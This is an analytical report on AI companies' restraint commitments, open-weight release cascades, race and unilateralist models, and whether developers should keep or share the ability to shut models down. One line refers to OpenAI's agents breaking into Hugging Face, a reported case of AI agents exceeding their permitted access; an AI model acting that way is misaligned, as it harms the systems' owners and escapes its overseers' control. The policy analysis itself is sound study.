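An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, which mostly concern "highly capable" models. In the current version, the term applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is the probable cause.

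| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
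| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless. A pause would set Anthropic back most in that situation, which may be the usual one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it would also be hard to find strong evidence that every competitor had its models under control.

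A competitor that had published the weights of a highly capable model would find it even harder to argue that it had contained the risk. One such release could therefore free Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors, even if every other competitor was careful.

These promises may soon apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The promise to delay while Anthropic is in the lead also covers models it "will imminently develop", so whether it applies may already depend mainly on how close competitors are.

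Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) also covers cases where Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because other companies' systems pose that risk anyway. Anthropic must then explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision and what benefits it expects. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

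Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy normally make the decision. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in it, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve. Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

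OpenAI's rules let it relax its safeguards only as far as it remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic's rules on marginal risk set no such limit, but they require more people to agree and more explanation. Outsiders could more easily check whether OpenAI had kept to its limit, if it shared enough information about its safeguards.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without changing the three promises in the table. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate. Later that month, it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

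In May, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The baseline is now a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so newer open models can't make Anthropic's own seem harmless. The July version of the policy requires Anthropic to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees; it had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

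Anthropic has also held back when it had not promised to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors seem not to have expected a six-week delay to cost it much. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

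The delay is evidence that a company may hold back in a close race even when no rule forces it to. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and can end it at any time. Under the old policy, it would have had to wait until its safeguards were good enough.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

Google DeepMind made a similar point in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a year before Anthropic's change. It wrote that some precautions would benefit society much less unless other developers adopted them too, so its own adoption might depend on theirs. Unlike OpenAI, it did not set conditions for such a decision.

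In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta judged a model's danger by whether it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model would not meet this test if people could already carry out the same attack with another one. A rival's release can therefore affect whether Meta considers a model dangerous, while under OpenAI's policy it can affect only the safeguards. Meta's approach influenced OpenAI, which also considers whether a danger is "net new" but compares it with older tools.

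The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The developer must also have no good reason to think the reference model's own risks are unacceptable. A company could use this rule to avoid repeating tests on a harmless model, but couldn't use a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own.

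### Do the clauses cover the off switch?

The policies deal mainly with safeguards and delays, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it would publish its weights because a rival had done so. Some safeguards depend on the developer's control over the model, such as OpenAI's monitoring of users and stopping those who try to cause severe harm. If OpenAI relaxed these in response to a rival, it could still shut the model down but might be slower to notice when it should.

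OpenAI would find it hard to use its marginal-risk clause to justify publishing the weights of a model it rates High. Its policy treats releasing weights as a major change that can require a new assessment. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the rival's. If the rival had published weights too, OpenAI would probably have to rely on safeguards that still work after the weights are downloaded, such as filtering the training data.

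Anthropic promises to keep its current filters, user vetting and protection of model weights whatever its rivals do. It recommends that the whole industry secure its models against the best-equipped states, but does not guarantee that it will do so alone. If Anthropic therefore protected a model less well and a state stole it, the company couldn't switch off the stolen copy.

The rules on marginal risk come closest to addressing the shutdown of a model. If Anthropic relies on a comparison with rivals, it must explain the benefits of "continuing to maintain our existing models" as well as of building new ones. Suppose it found that one of its models was helping hackers, but kept the model running because the hackers could download a similar one. If it considered the industry-wide risk high, it would have to defend that choice in its next risk report. None of these rules would require it to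 withdraw the model.

| Policy | What matters about rivals | What can change | Effect on the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | Any leading developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires | Could weaken monitoring and bans |
| Anthropic's appendix on competitors | How close competitors are and how careful they are | Whether Anthropic must delay | None directly |
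| Anthropic's rules on marginal risk | Competitors' systems already pose a high risk | The reasons it may give for going ahead, and who must approve | Could help justify keeping a model running |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether other developers adopt similar precautions | Which precautions it adopts | Could weaken protection of the weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | What people can already do with existing tools | Whether a model counts as dangerous | Could make it easier to publish weights |

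### The critics and Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it preferred that a company be honest about what it can do rather than make promises it would not keep.

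GovAI's preference makes sense if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway. But a promise can make a company more likely to do what it promised, because breaking it is embarrassing and employees can object. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons. By removing the requirement to stop, Anthropic gave up some of that pressure in exchange for a policy it was more likely to follow.

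The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing to build more powerful AI, Anthropic induces other companies to race as well. If he is right, the argument against pausing alone is partly circular, because Anthropic keeps going so that its rivals don't set the pace, but its competition makes them go faster.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a leading company speeds up the field, but thinks it can also start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its precautions. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

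There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's own experience. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But nobody has measured how much Anthropic also accelerated its rivals, so we can't tell which effect is larger. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate and points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully than from first place.

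Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. That reason to stop would apply regardless of what its rivals did, but Anthropic itself would decide when the condition was met.

Many people concerned about AI safety no longer trust the company to make that decision. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with it, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement.

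Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic thinks it can wait when its rivals have to follow the same rule.

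## Does restraint fail across the industry once one developer gives it up?

Restraint has not failed across the industry so far. Restraint here means a developer's choice to delay, limit or safeguard a release at some disadvantage to itself. By December 2026 more companies were publishing strong models than two years earlier, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still kept their best models closed. Restraint had weakened at some companies and grown at others. The main theories of how restraint fails predict a worse outcome than this, and according to one of them, a single developer willing to publish is enough to make restraint fail.

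### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer follows the rule that a release may add no more than 10% to the risk existing models already pose. The first release can raise the risk from 100 to 110. The next developer measures its model against 110, so it can raise the risk to 121. After ten releases the risk can reach about 259, even though every developer has kept the rule. If each release could add only 10% of the original risk, ten releases would at most double it, so the rest of the increase comes from the rising baseline.

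Every developer in this example shows restraint, but under the same rule one careless developer can also loosen the limit for everyone else. If a company ignores the rule and raises the risk from 100 to 150, the next developer may raise it to 165 and truthfully report that it added only 10%.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel made this objection to the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI had justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with existing models, an approach they call a "moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. The next developer's baseline then includes untested models as well as carefully tested ones.

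Because small increases can add up, Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the release threshold periodically. But their framework has another moving baseline, because it decides how much testing a model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, an open model could qualify for the simplified evaluation despite being more capable than one that needed full testing a year earlier. The framework limits this problem by setting fixed "red lines" and saying that developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses one.

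A fixed limit does stop the increase. A limit of 150 would rule out the fifth release in the example, which would raise the risk to 161.

The example also assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, it would still be about 55% higher after ten releases. If they cut it by 10% each time, it would be about 10% lower. The moving baseline is therefore most dangerous where defences, such as vaccines, improve slowly.

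### How one company's choice can lead to the next

Companies may also abandon restraint because others have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people have already made them, such as joining a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting exceed the costs for that person, who then acts too.

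In a hypothetical industry, five AI companies all keep their weights closed. Company A will publish its weights whatever the others do, so its threshold is 0. B will publish once one other company has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. A publishes, which is enough for B. Now two companies have published, which is enough for C, and D and E follow.

If B's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the cascade stops after A. A publishes, but B and C are both waiting for a second company to publish, and D and E are waiting for even more. Only one company's threshold has changed, and the average has risen only from 2 to 2.2. In Granovetter's own example, a hundred people have thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot.

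The two groups of companies are almost the same, though an observer might call the first reckless and the second responsible. One company's refusal to publish can protect the public from more than its own model, because B's refusal also keeps C, D and E from publishing. But a sixth company that publishes whatever happens would be enough to undo this protection. B and C would then have two open rivals and publish too, and D and E would follow.

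Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences of this kind. In the example, B might publish for an unrelated reason, such as a change of management, and restart the cascade. B could later return to a closed policy, but it could not withdraw the model.

Granovetter's cascade happens only if publishing becomes more attractive as more companies do it. That is plausible where safety is the concern, because keeping a model closed protects people less once a comparable open model exists. But the profit from publishing may fall as more companies publish. In *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* (Sunil, 2026), the analyst Neil Shah said there was "insatiable demand" for open models from outside China, and that Meta could meet it because most of its American competitors were proprietary. If OpenAI and Google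 had already published their best models, Meta would have had less to gain. A company with this motive becomes less likely to publish as others do, which works against a cascade.

### Cutting corners to win a race

A developer that fears losing may give up restraint even if no rival has. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

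A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens when

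*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*).

If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With five teams, full enmity and μ equal to 2, safety falls to 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the results of their formulas with full enmity and μ = 2.

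| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's progress. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows. AI companies are fairly close to this situation, since independent testers publish scores for every company's released models. A company that publishes the weights of a strong model may raise the risk further by helping its followers catch up and allowing new teams to join the race.

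The race model fits decisions about pausing development better than decisions about publishing weights. Teams in the model gain by skipping precautions, but a developer that skips tests before publishing may save very little time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, a delay that is unlikely to decide a race.

The model also assumes that there is a single winner and that only the winner's AI can do harm. With open weights, the fifth-place company's AI can do harm too, because many criminals don't need the best AI. The model also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else. A company whose open-weight AI helps fraudsters may lose almost nothing, so it has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

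Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, for example by sharing technology. OpenAI and Meta have shared technology by publishing model weights, but largely to compete with Chinese companies.

### One optimist is enough

Restraint can fail even if every developer is careful and wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's net benefit, with some random error. The step happens if anyone approves of it, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high.

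If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose publishing a certain model would do harm, with a true value of −1, and developers' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would publish it by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

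Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Open weights are similar because one release is enough for them to spread, and nobody can undo it.

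Other assumptions fit less well. AI companies can profit from publishing, so they probably err towards approval. But they read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent, and a mistaken release is less likely from ten of them than from ten companies working in isolation. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an action's value does not depend on who takes it, but Altman plainly thought it mattered whether the world's developers built on an American model or a Chinese one.

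A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse by demanding a larger expected benefit before it publishes, because if it is the only one that wants to publish, it is probably the most optimistic. In one version of the calculation, a developer that knows three others face the same choice should publish only if it estimates the value at more than 1, rather than more than 0. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who know how fallible they are largely avoid the problem.

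This correction works less well once another company has published. The next developer would no longer be the only one publishing, and it may take the earlier release as a sign that publishing is safe, even though the earlier developer may just have been the most mistaken about safety.

Restraint has held in at least one comparable case. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. But that pause lasted less than a year, and AI companies in rival countries would find a similar agreement harder to reach.

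Critics reply that acting without everyone's approval often does good, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues. Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge this difficulty. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably opposed the leak. A rule that always favoured the cautious majority would also have stopped the release of some open models that turned out to be useful, such as the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

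One publisher is enough for the curse to apply. If one company publishes a model that is very good at hacking, criminals can use it even if every other developer keeps its models closed. Shutting down a comparable closed model would then do little to stop them.

### What a cascade would look like

In a cascade, each company publishes its models because others have, and would have kept them closed if others had not. Several companies publishing one after another would not prove a cascade, because they might all be responding to the same outside event.

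The clearest sign of a cascade would be closed developers openly releasing their current best models, starting with the least reluctant, and citing earlier releases as their reason. For safeguards, it would be one company weakening its protections and others citing that change when they weakened their own. Evidence against a cascade would be closed developers staying closed after an equally capable open model appeared, or companies returning to closed models while their rivals were opening theirs.

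The table lists the main moves since OpenAI returned to publishing weights.

| When | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Published gpt-oss and kept GPT-5 closed |
| April 2026 | Meta | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards |
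| July 2026 | Thinking Machines | Published Inkling |
| August 2026 | Z.ai | Published GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay |
| October 2026 | Meta | Published Muse Spark Open and kept Muse Wonder closed |
| December 2026 | Amazon | Published Ergo |

### Meta's two changes of direction

Meta has changed direction twice. It began publishing its Llama models in February 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026.

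In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models that can run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented this as a challenge to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Meta kept the promise but did not extend it to its newest models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would publish the weights. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two desktop computers. By then it had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports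 that Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

Meta also shows some restraint with the models it does publish. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg has said Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them. But none of these measures lets Meta recall a model people have already downloaded.

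### Anthropic and the Chinese developers

Anthropic showed clear restraint in restricting Mythos Preview, though this was not a retreat from openness, because the company has never been known to publish the weights of a Claude model. About 150 organisations received the model from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) attributes the restriction to the model's ability to find security flaws.

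Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In August it gave more defenders access to the less restricted Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). So Anthropic relaxed its restraint in stages but kept control of the weights.

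Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has not stopped publishing model weights. It delayed GLM-5.3's weights but then released them in full. Reports of closed models from Z.ai and Alibaba had suggested that Chinese developers were becoming less open.

It is harder to tell whether Alibaba is becoming more or less open with its models. In July 2026 it previewed Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. The investor Tunguz (2026) mentioned it among that summer's open-source releases, but a preview doesn't show that Alibaba published the weights. Even if Alibaba kept this model closed, it might still be publishing others, as Meta does.

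### Does the record fit a cascade?

The record only partly supports the idea that when one developer gives up restraint, others follow. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have all published strong models since DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI and Meta both named Chinese competition as a reason. But they may have been responding to the same Chinese models rather than to one another. In that case, Meta would have published Muse Spark Open even if OpenAI had kept gpt-oss closed.

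Meta's timing supports this explanation. It was becoming more cautious about openness in the summer of 2025, shortly before OpenAI published gpt-oss, and launched a closed model eight months after that release. If Meta had been waiting for an American rival to publish first, it should have become more open.

When Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed models in the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not respond by releasing the weights of their own best models. This is some evidence that a comparable open model does not, on its own, cause closed developers to release their weights.

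Safeguards have not collapsed since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In the best-known later moves, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic delayed training its next model.

This evidence is weak, since only a few companies can build such models and outsiders rarely see how they decide. The closed developers might all have high thresholds that nobody has yet reached. A company might also loosen a filter or shorten its testing without announcing it. A cascade of such changes would be much harder to notice than a release of weights.

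### Profit or safety?

Profit explains fairly well which models companies publish. Companies that are behind have the most to gain from publishing. Nolan suggests that Meta, whose models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. Profit could also explain why OpenAI has kept o3 and GPT-4o closed even though open models have overtaken them.

Zuckerberg had earlier argued for openness on commercial grounds, saying that publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" when competition is close (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). On this reasoning, a company loses less by publishing when its rivals are strong, which could lead one company after another to publish even if none of them thought about safety. But Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, so it apparently thinks its best model is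 worth protecting.

European law gives developers another reason to release models openly, though probably a small one. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risks, so the most capable models, which matter most here, are the least likely to benefit.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and argues that companies should distribute superintelligence widely. Someone who believed this might publish weights even if no rival had, so his stated reason has little to do with the claim that keeping weights closed is useless. Kitson reports that Zuckerberg has also suggested it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. His argument seems to apply to Muse Wonder too, so it does not explain why Meta kept that model closed. Wang's reference to security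 and performance could mean concern about misuse, a wish to protect a valuable product, or both.

Safety explains the delays better. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to far more customers in April, and Z.ai could have published GLM-5.3 on the day it announced the model. Both companies waited although strong open models were already available. But the delays may also have brought good publicity, and one lasted only two weeks and the other only about two months, so they don't show how much either company would give up for safety.

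## Should developers give up the off switch, or should it be extended to others?

If open rivals make one developer's off switch worth little, the developer loses less by giving it up. But governments could instead restrict the rivals, which would make the switch worth more. The switch's low value isn't enough to choose between these responses, because it assumes the rivals carry on as they are. Investing in defence makes sense either way, but the case for a closed developer to publish its newest model is still weak.

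The earlier misuse example, again with invented figures, shows how much the effect of a shutdown depends on what else changes. Over a year, people would do 100 units of harm with one closed model. After a shutdown, 80% of the misuse moves to an open model, where each use does 70% as much harm. Each row after the first changes one thing.

| What changes | Harm if the closed model stays on | Harm if the developer shuts it down | Harm the shutdown prevents |
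|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| Better defences halve the harm from every model | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| Limits on rivals cut the share that moves to 20% | 100 | 14 | 86 |
| Safer open models do half as much harm per use | 100 | 28 | 72 |

Better defences halve the value of the shutdown, but alone they prevent more harm than the shutdown does alone. Safer open models and limits on rivals make the shutdown much more useful. The table leaves out the harm done by people who used open models from the start, which all three measures would also reduce.

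### Accept open models and invest in defence

If computer systems were secured, as Uren advises, criminals could still switch to an open model, but they would do less damage with any model.

Many technology companies also want governments to accept open models. On Friday 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face among the original signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). SpaceX also joined that weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The August list in Microsoft's *Open Weights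 and American AI Leadership* (2026) does not include Anthropic.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter. The signatories accept that a developer can't control weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also think relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because someone could break into one, or it could fail in a way outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

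None of this requires a closed developer to publish its own weights. OpenAI could sign the letter and keep its best models closed, because opposing a ban on other companies' open models is different from giving up its own off switch. Two days before the letter, an Axios headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), had put OpenAI on the other side of the debate.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) goes further than the letter. It criticises OpenAI and Meta for publishing weaker models while keeping their best ones closed. It argues that even the most capable models should be open by default, and that governments should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Others can also help prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software flaws,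 and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who buys it.

AI Frontiers accepts that closed developers' controls measurably lower some risks. It considers the drawbacks too great, because everyone would have to rent an essential technology from a few companies and could not inspect it or adapt it properly. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

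The existence of comparable open models is a weak argument for giving up the off switch. A company that publishes the world's best model creates a substitute where there was none, and its off switch was most valuable before that substitute existed. The proposal therefore depends on the danger being small or the defences being good. The best models now give hackers more than a negligible advantage, since GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox and OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". In 2025, AI Frontiers could still argue that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages".

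Amodei's main objection to relying on defence concerns biology. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

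Defenders of open models can reply that an attacker needs more than a model. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks on DNA orders as one way to make a society more resilient, and they argue that whether an open model is too dangerous depends on how well prepared the society is. But the checks have to be in place before the model is released, and they help less if the materials are as easy to get as Amodei fears. The case for accepting open models is therefore stronger for hacking, where a software company can fix a flaw in weeks, than for biological weapons.

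Better defences against criminals also don't replace the off switch when the fault is in the model itself.

### Bring rivals under similar limits

Amodei does not want to ban open-weight models, and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He calls those without dangerous abilities a "public good". US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei thinks this would protect Anthropic from competition without making anyone safer, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes. Such a ban would affect which models lawful customers switch to after a shutdown, without changing attackers' options.

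He proposes three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- Governments should act against large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models.
- Developers should have to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before releasing it.

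All three would change the premise that a comparable model is freely available. Chip controls and action against distillation would delay the open model. In the earlier example, the open model arrived six months after the closed one, and shutting down the closed model four months after its release prevented 53% of the harm over the following year. If the open model had taken 12 months to arrive, the same shutdown would have prevented about 81%.

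But Amodei's main reason for these two measures is to stop authoritarian governments from building more powerful AI than the United States. He writes that whether the models have open weights is irrelevant to that purpose.

Testing could keep a dangerous substitute from appearing, but only if someone can stop the release of a model that fails. Amodei does not propose a pass mark or explain what should happen to a model that fails. He says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would therefore need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. An agreement on hacking would probably be harder to reach, since governments use hacking against one another.

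Some people inside AI companies want broader limits. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, Willison reports. The tools would have to be built before any limits could be imposed, so the effort would do nothing soon about the models people can already download.

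The most common objection is that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors, which critics such as David Sacks call regulatory capture. Axios points out that closed developers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced abilities. Even rules that apply equally to everyone can be harder on open developers. AI Frontiers explains that closed developers can more easily comply with licensing and liability rules because they control how people use their models.

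Amodei replies that closed models would face the same tests, while less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The exemption would protect small companies, but not a large open developer such as Moonshot. Chip controls would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, no matter how safe their models were. Anthropic would therefore probably gain commercially from Amodei's proposals, which is a reason for someone independent to design the tests.

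The two sides are closer on testing than their dispute over the letter suggests. AI Frontiers would accept a rule requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government testers and explain their decision to publish. Developers would still decide whether to publish under this rule, but a binding test could take that decision away from them.

Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026) argues that Anthropic had already made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the government made it withdraw its models. Anthropic did complain then that officials had acted over an ability other models shared. But a test for all capable models would address that complaint, so Anthropic can ask for one and refuse to sign the letter without contradicting itself.

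### Make open releases safer

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to make it less useful to criminals. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: developers can publish green models in full, should release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back red ones. The limits should be stricter than for a closed model, because the developer has to consider how other people could modify the weights.

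**Staged release** delays when a substitute becomes available, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues explain that a developer can use the time to watch for unexpected uses and improve its safeguards. The delay is most valuable if the developer is prepared to cancel the final stage.

Researchers are also working on ways to share part of a model without losing control of it. One is to run some of the model on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's, so the developer can stop the model by withdrawing its part. But Casper and colleagues report that nobody understands well how securely a developer could keep its part of a large model secret, and constant communication between the two computers slows the model down. Another is to give users an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of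 parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

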